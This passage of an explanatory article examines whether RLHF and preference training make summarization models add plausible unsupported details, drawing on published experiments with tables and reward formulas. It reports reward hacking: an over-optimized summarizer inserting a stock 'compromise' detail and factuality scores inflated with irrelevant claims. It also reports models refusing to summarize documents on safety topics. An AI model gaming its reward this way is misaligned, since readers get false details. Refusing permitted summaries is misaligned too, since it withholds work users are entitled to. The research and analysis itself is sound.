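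GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation for the same tickets. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available, while the mood field accepted only values from a fixed list. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled every field correctly.

Instructions helped less than the design of the form. Usman told the models not to infer people's feelings and to state when there was no evidence. In an earlier version of the prose task, this cut invented reactions from 39 to 4 percent. When the form required every field to be filled in, the instructions made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, though each had only ten trials.

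These tasks ask for specific values, so they are closer to data extraction than to ordinary summarizing. *ExtractBench* (2026), an extraction benchmark, counts a value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination and a missing value as an omission. A test that counted only omissions would favor models that guess.

Many real summaries also follow a form. Clinical notes in the SOAP format have a section for the doctor's findings. This may be why one AI scribe recorded findings from an examination that never took place, although the study that reported the error did not test its cause.

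## Whether reward favours fluent and complete summaries

A person who compares two boiler summaries without rereading the note may well prefer the one with "an engineer" to the one with "someone" because it reads as more complete. Training on human preferences could turn that small advantage into a habit of adding such details. The argument's premises are that raters prefer summaries that read as complete, that they often don't check each detail against the source, that the reward model learns this preference, and that optimization amplifies it.

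### How a preference becomes a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The models are long out of date, but the paper documents every stage of the process.

Human labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the reward model learned scores r whose difference predicts the choice:

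P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

where x is the post. The summarizer was next trained by reinforcement learning to maximize

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to summary y after supervised fine-tuning, and π_RL(y | x) is the probability it gives now. The second term penalizes the model for making a summary more probable than it was after fine-tuning. With the researchers' β of 0.05, doubling a summary's probability lowers the reward by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 points. The penalty discourages the model from settling on a single type of output and keeps its summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

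The penalty protects bad habits as well as good ones. On average, the total reward is highest when

π_RL(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

so the starting probability always remains a factor. Suppose the fine-tuned model is three times as likely to write a boiler summary with "an engineer" as the same summary with "someone". These are the illustrative odds after full optimization with β = 0.05:

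| Reward model's scores | Odds of "an engineer" against "someone" |
|---|---|
| Equal | 3 to 1 |
| "An engineer" higher by 0.1 | 22 to 1 |
| "Someone" higher by 0.1 | 1 to 2.5 |

If the reward model gives summaries the same score with or without the addition, the addition stays as common as before. Even a small difference in score can make it much more or less common. A difference of 0.1 means that the reward model predicts only 52.5 percent of raters would choose the higher-scoring summary. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the effect would be smaller in practice. The formula still supports the last premise, but optimization amplifies a lower score for additions as readily as a higher one.

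### What the Reddit raters preferred

Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 posts, each with a short summary by its author, and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the post authors' own 61 percent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, with only supervised fine-tuning, 43 percent of the time.

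Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, meant how far the post supported the summary's statements. The models trained on feedback scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45 percent of the summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, 20 percent of those from its supervised counterpart, and 23 percent of the human summaries.

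Fluency explained little of the difference in quality between models, since all of them scored high on coherence. Completeness mattered more, as coverage rose and fell with overall quality across models. The models trained on feedback also learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

It is reasonable for raters to prefer summaries that cover more, but this preference encourages models to add details only if raters also forgive unsupported ones. Some of the paper's examples suggest that they do. In one post, a woman fears that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary stated only this fear. The other also covered her trouble with the bridal party, but described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never said. Four of seven labelers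 chose the fuller, inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often raters make that choice.

In another post, a young man is unsure whether a girl sees their dates as a relationship, and he mentions in passing that it is exam season. His own summary says they "took it slow due to exams", a cause the post never gives. The labeler gave the summary 4 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 overall, so they apparently noticed a problem but gave it little weight. A human-written news summary in the same paper also got 4 for accuracy, and 6 for coverage, but only 3 overall.

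The instructions allowed for such judgments. They listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, and accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can't penalize an addition they don't notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked the errors in each output, and the researchers carefully checked a subset.

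One type of error, "inconsistency", meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request, which for a summary includes the article. The table shows how often each group found it, leaving out cases where the model refused to answer:

| Instructed tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious text, but at only about a seventh of the researchers' rate in authoritative text. The researchers found more errors in authoritative outputs than in cautious ones, while the crowd workers found fewer. These figures combine all three tasks, so the gap for summaries alone could be larger or smaller. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and their labels aren't a perfect standard.

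Even the errors that raters noticed had a limited effect on their preferences. In a separate experiment, one group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 outputs while another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. People also preferred longer outputs, up to the point where they became repetitive.

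This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for ordinary crowd workers. A plausible addition to a summary has the same advantage as an authoritative tone, because readers can't tell from the words "will send an engineer" that the detail is a guess.

### What reward models learn

A reward model trained on such choices could copy, exaggerate or miss the raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking people to make small improvements to summaries. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. An appendix gives slightly different figures for these edits (66.0 and 76.2 percent). It also reports that when the edit lengthened the summary, the model scored the improved version higher 89.2 percent of the time and people preferred it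 88.6 percent of the time.

The reward model thus exaggerated a bias that people already had. This matters because the simplest way to correct an added detail is often to delete it. A reward model that undervalues shortening edits would raise the boiler summary's score too little when "without heating" is cut, though this bias would not affect changing "an engineer" to "someone".

Another of their tests is more relevant to the question because it only added an unsupported ending. The researchers took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. Such posts don't ask for advice, so a reward model should prefer the original summary. The smaller reward model did so only 34.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent for the larger one. Many other posts in the training data do ask for advice, and the smaller model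 had probably learned that good summaries tend to end this way. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake, so the bias isn't inevitable.

Later preference training often replaces human raters with a language model judge. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of summaries that human annotators had already assessed. In one set of 250 pairs, the summaries were similar in length but one was more faithful. In the other sets, the summaries were equally faithful but one was more complete, or equally complete but one was more concise. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was marked correct only if it chose the better summary both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

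| Judge | Chose the more faithful | Chose the more complete | Chose the more concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59.2% | 63.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 56.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.4% | 60.6% | 26.2% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 70.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Although the instructions put faithfulness first, all three language models used as judges were better at recognizing completeness than faithfulness. They did about as well as guessing on conciseness, which suggests that they penalized unnecessary words only slightly. MiniCheck, a much smaller model built to detect unsupported claims, did best on faithfulness.

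These judges are no longer current, and the unfaithful summaries contained misstatements as well as additions. A judge that writes out a verdict may also behave differently from a reward model that outputs a score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models, but on factual answers rather than summaries. The reward models were worse at rejecting errors that language models had made naturally than errors that language models had been instructed to make, so a test with planted additions may overstate how well a reward model performs.

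### Too much optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models against a reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the initial model. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. With further optimization, the reward model's scores kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

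The paper prints eight summaries from a heavily over-optimized model next to the human ones. For a post about a broken fridge, the model wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and then demanded help. The human summary mentions a month's delay and numerous discussions but no compromise. Six of the eight model summaries mention an attempted compromise, and none of the human summaries does. The paper doesn't include the original posts, but it is unlikely that six of them described an attempted compromise. The model seems to have learned to add a stock detail that raised the score of almost any story about a conflict.

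This is an extreme case. The researchers measured drift by the average of log[π_RL / π_SFT] over the model's own summaries, which was 14 and 18 for the two final models and about 250 for this one. Its output is obviously not a good summary, whereas the additions that matter in practice sound right. Still, the case shows that a reward can favor an unsupported detail strongly enough for a model to repeat it everywhere.

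### Rewards for answers from memory

Much of the research on reward and hallucination concerns questions that a model answers from memory, without a source text, so the results apply to summaries only by analogy.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, argue that standard rewards favor longer and more detailed answers, which contain more false claims. They also ran a small experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. The model was more accurate when it could consult retrieved documents, so the researchers tried to teach it to write that way without them. The factuality score is the percentage of claims that are correct:

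| How the biographies were produced | Factuality score | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with documents | 55.4 | 15.9 |
| Base model from memory | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| After fine-tuning on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| After preference training that favored biographies written with documents | 23.5 | 34.9 |
| After preference training that favored the more factual of the model's own biographies | 41.6 | 20.7 |

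Preference training on the more accurate biographies made the model much less accurate. The biographies contained facts that the model didn't know, so it apparently learned to write in the same amount of detail and make up what it didn't know. Similarly, if raters reward a summary for a correct detail from outside the source, such as the year of an election, the model may learn to supply a year even when it has to guess. This would resemble learning from reference summaries whose writers knew more than the source contained.

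Lin and colleagues proposed using a separate reward for factual accuracy, and reported that this made answers more accurate without making them less helpful. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated the experiment and confirmed only the gain in accuracy. Their version scored 54.2 for factuality, above the published 47.9, but its answers beat those of the model without factuality training in only 37.7 percent of comparisons, against the published 51.2 percent. They had to use different reward models and a different judge, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the judge's preference for the model without factuality training is what one would expect if accuracy and apparent helpfulness conflict.

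Even a reward built on fact-checking can favor length. One method that Amatya and colleagues tested uses

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. Applied to a summary, this would give four claims, all supported, a score of 4/5, or 0.80. Ten claims with one unsupported would score 9/11, or 0.82. The longer text wins despite its addition. The full reward also has other terms, but 36 percent of the biographies from the model trained this way contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found a similar problem with another graded factuality score, which models could raise with irrelevant facts or with statements too general to be wrong.

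In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way most tests are graded. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty.

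Changing the rewards changes behavior. Another method in Amatya and colleagues' comparison gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores higher on average than declining only if 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3. The released model declined most questions in a standard factual test, and some of the researchers' own training runs ended in constant refusals.

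Unlike a model answering a quiz question, a model writing a summary can leave out a detail the source doesn't give, or repeat the source's "someone", without having to say it doesn't know. It has an incentive to guess only if graders look for that detail, for example because their checklist comes from a reference summary that says "an engineer" instead. Rewarding coverage could create this incentive, especially if graders notice missing details more readily than unsupported ones.

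### Raters who check the source

The main objection to this argument is that a summary is much easier to check than an answer from memory. A rater can read the boiler note in a few seconds and see that it never mentions an engineer. If raters do this and mark down the addition, the same training will make additions rarer.

To get careful raters, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The accuracy instructions capped the score at 5 out of 7 if a summary said anything, however small, that the post did not. Careful raters can also be too cautious, since labelers in earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues preferred copied text.

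The same labelers did penalize additions in news summaries. They often preferred the first three sentences of an article to the highlights the news site had published as its summary. The researchers looked into 20 cases, out of 143, where the highlights had lost badly. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, and in 13 they left out a key point. The added information was probably true, but the labelers had only the article to check it against and treated it as made up. Supervised fine-tuning would have taught a model to imitate those highlights, while training on these labelers' preferences would have taught it not to.

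The questions developers ask raters partly determine what the raters look for. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely when raters had first checked the output for errors. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people and language-model judges rated faithfulness separately from other qualities. Both groups rated human-written summaries as more faithful and informative than those of five recent models, but several models matched or slightly beat the human writers on coherence and conciseness.

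Developers can also instruct the judge to put faithfulness first. *OpenGenAlign* (2025), a collection of preference data for training reward models, tells its judge to compare news summaries first on hallucination, then on comprehensiveness, then on conciseness. *TrueBrief* (2026) builds the preference into the training pairs. A language model rewrites sentences of a good summary to include baseless information, and the summarizer learns to prefer the original. This made models with fewer than 3 billion parameters markedly more faithful, but the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as models got larger. These deliberate additions may also be easier to recognize than the ones a model makes on its own.

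The reward still depends on what counts as support from the source. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) uses a reward model that checks each sentence of an answer against its source but is instructed to accept any reasonable inference as faithful. It could therefore flag an invented first name but approve an added detail such as "without heating".

The objection is strongest for short sources. The Reddit posts were at most 512 tokens long, but a hospital record or a court filing can be many times that length. Checking every detail in a summary of such a document takes far longer than forming an impression of how well it reads. Using language models as judges doesn't remove the difficulty, since Xu and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy also tended to fall as the sources and responses got longer.

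## Whether RLHF raises or lowers the rate of additions

Raters who check the source can teach a model to add less, and raters who go by how a summary reads can teach it to add more. To see which effect RLHF has had in practice, researchers have to compare models from before and after it. "Before" can mean either the base model or the SFT model that usually comes between the two. If B, S and R are the rates of additions in the base model, the SFT model and the RLHF model, then

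R − B = (S − B) + (R − S)

The effect of RLHF is the difference in the rate of additions between the finished assistant and the SFT model it was trained from. A company that compares the assistant with the base model instead measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. If SFT lowers the rate and RLHF then reverses part of that drop, the assistant will have a lower rate than the base model even though RLHF raised it.

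### RLHF with and without SFT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made both comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using GPT-2, a small and now outdated base model. They trained one version directly on human preferences, and another on human-written summaries first, followed by the same preference training. Each run used about 60,000 human judgments, in which a labeler picked the best of four summaries.

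The researchers then read 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles from each model. They counted the summaries that made only statements the source supported:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| RLHF only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

RLHF made a very large difference to the base model. When applied after SFT, RLHF increased the number of accurate summaries by only three for Reddit posts and one for news articles, which could easily be chance.

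The most accurate model mostly copied. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news, compared with 6 and 30 percent for the model that had SFT first. Suppose that copied text is always accurate and that everything else the model writes is only as accurate as the base model's output, which is 6 in 30, or 20 percent. The expected share of accurate Reddit summaries is then

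0.71 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 0.77

or 23 out of 30, compared with the 26 that the researchers counted. For news, the same calculation gives 29.5, compared with 29. This is rough, because the copying figures count sentences and the accuracy figures count summaries. But copying alone could explain nearly all of the improvement.

Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. The base model already copied sometimes, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labelers favored copied sentences because they are quicker to check than new ones. Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles.

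The timing of the labelers' judgments also mattered. In the main runs, they kept comparing new summaries as the model changed. When the reward model was trained only on the base model's summaries, the resulting summarizer was often inaccurate, since a reward model can't reliably penalize a kind of error missing from its training data.

The accuracy counts include misstatements as well as additions. The models trained with SFT paraphrased more and often swapped names or merged sentences in ways the source didn't support. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can make summaries much more faithful, but it doesn't show whether RLHF reduces additions in a model that uses its own words. Stiennon and colleagues' later study is better evidence on that point, because its models used their own words and still scored higher on accuracy after RLHF than after SFT alone.

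### InstructGPT and its two baselines

OpenAI next used RLHF to train models for general requests, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked outputs to train the reward model. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, have also been superseded, but their results can seem to support either side of the argument about whether RLHF raises or lowers the rate of additions.

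Labelers recorded whether an output contained a hallucination. For closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, this meant information that was not in the request. They found such information in 21 percent of InstructGPT's outputs and 41 percent of GPT-3's. That is a comparison with the base model. A chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, also includes the model after SFT alone:

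| Model | Outputs with a hallucination | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| SFT only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

In percentage points, the change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is

−24.2 = −33.6 + 9.4

SFT lowered the rate by 33.6 points, and RLHF then raised it by 9.4. The paper gives a higher rate for InstructGPT than the post does (21 percent rather than 17.2), but both are more than twice the SFT rate. On these figures, InstructGPT invented details less often than GPT-3, even though RLHF made invention more common.

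The comparison with GPT-3 partly tests whether a model does the task at all. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. A base model that responds to "Summarize this email" the same way can easily produce text unrelated to the email. The researchers also took many of the test prompts from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which they acknowledge probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Labelers judging overall quality preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

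The comparison with SFT is fairer, because both models had learned to follow instructions. Length could still explain part of the difference. If every claim has the same independent chance of being invented, InstructGPT's outputs would need about 2.3 times as many claims as the SFT model's to raise the rate from 7.8 to 17.2 percent:

ln(1 − 0.172) / ln(1 − 0.078) ≈ 2.3

RLHF tends to make outputs longer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found this both in models trained on human preferences and in models trained on another language model's preferences. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on human preferences to those from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73 percent of the time. For the model trained on another model's preferences, the figure was 71 percent. Both still did better than the SFT model after a correction for length. But evaluators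 ranked the summaries by overall quality, so a summary could have won because it covered the source better, added fewer details, or added details that sounded right.

The InstructGPT figures also mix summaries with other tasks. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 4.2 percent asked for a summary, 6.6 percent for a rewrite, 2.6 percent for an answer from a given text and 1.9 percent for information to be extracted. If the test prompts had the same mix and all four types counted as closed-domain, just over a quarter of the outputs used to calculate these rates were summaries.

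Ouyang and colleagues mention a difference in labeler instructions that could help explain the increase. During training, labelers prioritized helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. Training could therefore reward an unsupported detail that made an answer seem more helpful, while the evaluation could count the same detail as an error. This fits the argument that reward favors text that seems complete, but the researchers didn't test it by training a second model with the priorities reversed.

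TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common myths when they answer questions from memory. RLHF doubled the SFT model's score on this test but increased hallucinations on closed-domain tasks. The same training can therefore make a model more truthful about the world but less faithful to a source. Preference training doesn't always improve answers from memory, though, as Lin and colleagues' experiment with biographies showed.

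### Answering from a passage

RLHF might increase additions by making a model rely less on the text it receives. OpenAI's results on SQuAD 2.0 are relevant to this. In this benchmark, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it, or replies "Not in background" if the passage doesn't give the answer. These are the F1 scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, where 100 is perfect:

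| Model | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| SFT only | 57.7 | 65.9 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 43.7 | 52.0 |
| SFT, then RLHF mixed with pretraining | 59.9 | 69.9 |

RLHF lowered the score by 14 points in both columns. OpenAI mostly avoided this loss by continuing to train the model on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF. This mixed version, which the name InstructGPT normally refers to, did as well as GPT-3 when the prompt included worked examples.

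F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the expected one, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than the same answer in two words. RLHF may therefore have made the model wordier rather than made it rely less on the passage. But the drop remained even with worked examples, which show the model how short the answers should be. This suggests that wordiness isn't the whole explanation. The test doesn't measure how often the model gave an answer that wasn't in the passage.

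### Documents that contradict the model

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results for each training stage in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They tested what happens when a document contradicts something the model has learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of an institution announcing the results of a large study. The documents in a pair follow the same template but make conflicting claims. For example, one recommends that infants sleep on their backs, which matches what the models have learned, and the other that they sleep on their stomachs.

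A faithful summary reports the claim as stated in the document, though it may add a clearly separate disclaimer. A language model judged whether each summary was faithful, and on a sample of 100, its judgments always matched the majority of five human annotators.

The table shows how often models were faithful to documents that contradicted them. The preference training was DPO, and the last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

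| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Tulu 3 (70 billion parameters) | 92.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | 94.3% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 86.6% | 71.9% | 75.9% |

Preference training made all four models less faithful to these documents, by 7.5 to 27.4 percentage points. The last stage changed little. On documents that agreed with what the models had learned, faithfulness was about 96 to 99 percent at every stage, so the models could summarize texts of this kind.

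Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this behavior from hallucination because the models mainly suppress or alter content that is in the document. But two of their categories involve additions. A summary may insert a judgment that isn't in the document, such as "debunked", or report the claim and then correct it. A reader could easily mistake either addition for part of the document. The other categories include weakening the claim, reversing it and refusing to summarize.

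The researchers' detailed results show how much of the change came from additions. These are the shares of summaries of contradictory documents for the larger model in each family, in the version of the test with no system prompt (a general instruction placed before the request).

| Model and stage | Inserted judgment | Appended correction | Claim reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
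| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 11.6% | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B after SFT | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B after DPO | 1.3% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

Preference training increased one kind of addition. Inserted judgments and appended corrections together rose from 0 to 12.9 percent for Tulu and from 0.8 to 6.1 percent for Olmo. Reversed claims rose by about as much or more.

These additions differ from adding "an engineer" because the document contradicts what the model has learned, and the model inserts what it learned instead. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, where the models did not firmly favor either side, they were about equally faithful to both documents in a pair. The test also checks only the document's central claim, so a summary that got the claim right but invented the number of patients could still count as faithful.

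Models also differed in ways the overall rates don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 66.7 percent of the contradictory documents. Of those on safety-related topics, it refused to summarize 46.6 percent and reversed the claim in just 1.3 percent. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the document. Seven models also summarized 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. They were unfaithful in 37 to 46 percent of cases when asked directly for a summary. They mostly softened the claims and almost never reversed them.

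To include a base model, Zahraei and colleagues had the finished Olmo 3 7B write 128 summaries of each document. They kept the documents for which it wrote both faithful and unfaithful summaries. They then scored every summary with the base model and the model from each later training stage. The score was the pointwise mutual information between the summary and the document, divided by the summary's length in tokens. A model that keeps to the document should give higher scores to the faithful summaries.

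Every version of the model favored the faithful summary more than half the time. On safety-related topics, the base model did so more often than the finished model, and the rate was lowest after DPO. But on facts, mathematics and contested questions, the finished model favored faithful summaries more often than the base model. This method shows only which of two existing summaries a model assigns a higher probability, not how often a base model would write an unfaithful one.

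### Safety data and the reward model

Developers train assistants not to spread dangerous or prejudiced claims, which could explain why the models resisted these documents. To test this, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with the Tulu 3 data, once with all of it and once without the examples that a classifier had labeled as safety-related. They measured the gap between how often the model was faithful to documents it agreed with and to documents that contradicted it:

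| Training | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety topics after DPO by 7.5 points. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on those topics, but about four fifths of the gap remained. Across all topics, DPO added 12.1 points to the gap with the safety data and 11.5 without it, so most of the effect must come from something else in the preference data or from the training method. The classifier may have missed some safety examples, but it caught many, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

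The researchers also examined the preferences themselves, using the reward model released with Tulu 3. They gave it pairs of short responses written from templates, one faithful to the document and one not, and recorded how often it scored the faithful one higher:

| Documents | Faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contested questions | 97.4% |
| Difficult mathematics | 95.7% |
| Safety topics overall | 78.6% |
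| Health misinformation only | 50.0% |
| False statements of well-known facts | 23.1% |

This reward model generally favors faithful responses. It has no preference on health misinformation, and it prefers the unfaithful response when a document makes a false claim about a well-known fact, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. It seems to reward factual accuracy even when the task is to report what a text says.

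On safety topics, the reward model scored unfaithful model-written summaries slightly higher on average than faithful ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The unfaithful summaries were often fluent corrections, which may have scored well because of their writing. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so all of these scores are only indirect evidence of what the model learned from the preference data.

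Rewarding models for being right about the world could also encourage true additions, such as "animated" in DeepSeek-R1's summary about the film *Rio*. The Tulu experiments didn't test this, because they varied only how the responses treated each document's central claim.

### Changing what training rewards

If preference training can push a model away from its source, other preferences might push it back. Zahraei and colleagues went back to the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after SFT and repeated only the DPO stage. They used 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a contradictory document. The results are for a plain request to summarize, without a system prompt:

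| Training | Faithful when the document agrees | Faithful when it contradicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 points |
| SFT and standard DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 points |
| SFT and DPO with faithful summaries preferred | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 points |

The new pairs halved the gap left by standard DPO, but the retrained model was still no more faithful to contradictory documents than the SFT model it started from. The experiment shows that DPO doesn't have to reduce faithfulness much, but gives less reason to think DPO improved on SFT. Standard Tulu training also teaches many other skills, and the researchers didn't check whether the retrained model had lost any of them.

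*TrueBrief* used training pairs to teach small models to reject unsupported additions, and it had more success with ordinary documents. Together with the InstructGPT result, this suggests that the effect of preference training depends largely on which summaries the preferences favor.

Developers could also reward support from the source directly, by using an entailment detector's score as the reward. In the earlier detector example, the claim about "an engineer" scored 0.45. Suppose that changing it to "someone" raised that score to 0.95. The average over the summary's four claims would rise by 0.125. With the same starting odds of 3 to 1 and the same β of 0.05 as in the earlier reward example, the odds after full optimization would be

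3 × e^(−0.125/0.05) ≈ 0.25

The model would then be about four times as likely to write "someone". These values are illustrative. The same reward would also favor copying, so the developer would have to reward coverage or new wording, which could bring back some additions.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

None of these experiments measures the effect of RLHF on plausible additions alone. A clean test would take one model at three points (base, after SFT and after RLHF), have each version summarize the same documents, and count additions separately from misstatements. Many of the documents should resemble the boiler note, with gaps to fill and nothing that contradicts common knowledge.

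A comparison of base, SFT and RLHF models would have to use the same prompt for all three. A base model needs worked examples to produce summaries reliably, so the other two should get them as well. Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as a stage of training. When Zahraei and colleagues added an explicit instruction to be faithful, the score of Olmo 3 32B after DPO on contradictory documents rose from 71.9 to 87.4 percent, slightly above the 86.6 percent the SFT version scored without the instruction. The same instruction lowered the score of the finished Tulu 3 8B from 73.2 to 68.0 percent. Adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also changed the type of error. Tulu 3 70B after DPO reversed 27.2 percent of the claims on safety topics without it and 46.9 percent with it.

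If RLHF changes the length of summaries, it can lower the rate of additions by one measure and raise it by another. Suppose an SFT model writes five claims per summary, each with a 4 percent chance of being an addition, and an RLHF model writes ten claims, each with a 3 percent chance. If the chances are independent, 18.5 percent of the SFT model's summaries and 26.3 percent of the RLHF model's contain at least one addition. In this example, RLHF makes additions rarer per claim but more common per summary. A test should therefore report both rates or compare summaries with the same number of claims.

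Copying is harder to control for because it may be one of the ways RLHF reduces additions. Comparing summaries with equal amounts of copying would remove most of the benefit that Ziegler and colleagues measured, so it would be the wrong way to measure how RLHF changes summaries overall. But copying has to be held fixed to test whether RLHF makes a model add fewer details when it uses its own words. A complete test would make the comparison both ways.

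The detector must also work equally well on all three versions, even though RLHF changes a model's style. People could estimate its errors on each version by checking a random sample of that version's summaries, including some the detector did not flag.

Such a test would need far more than 30 summaries per model. Distinguishing a rate of 8 percent from one of 11 percent takes about 1,500 summaries from each model, by the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Fewer would be enough if the models tended to add details when summarizing the same documents. Outside researchers could run the test now on the published stages of Olmo 3, although its base model was already trained on instructions with answers.
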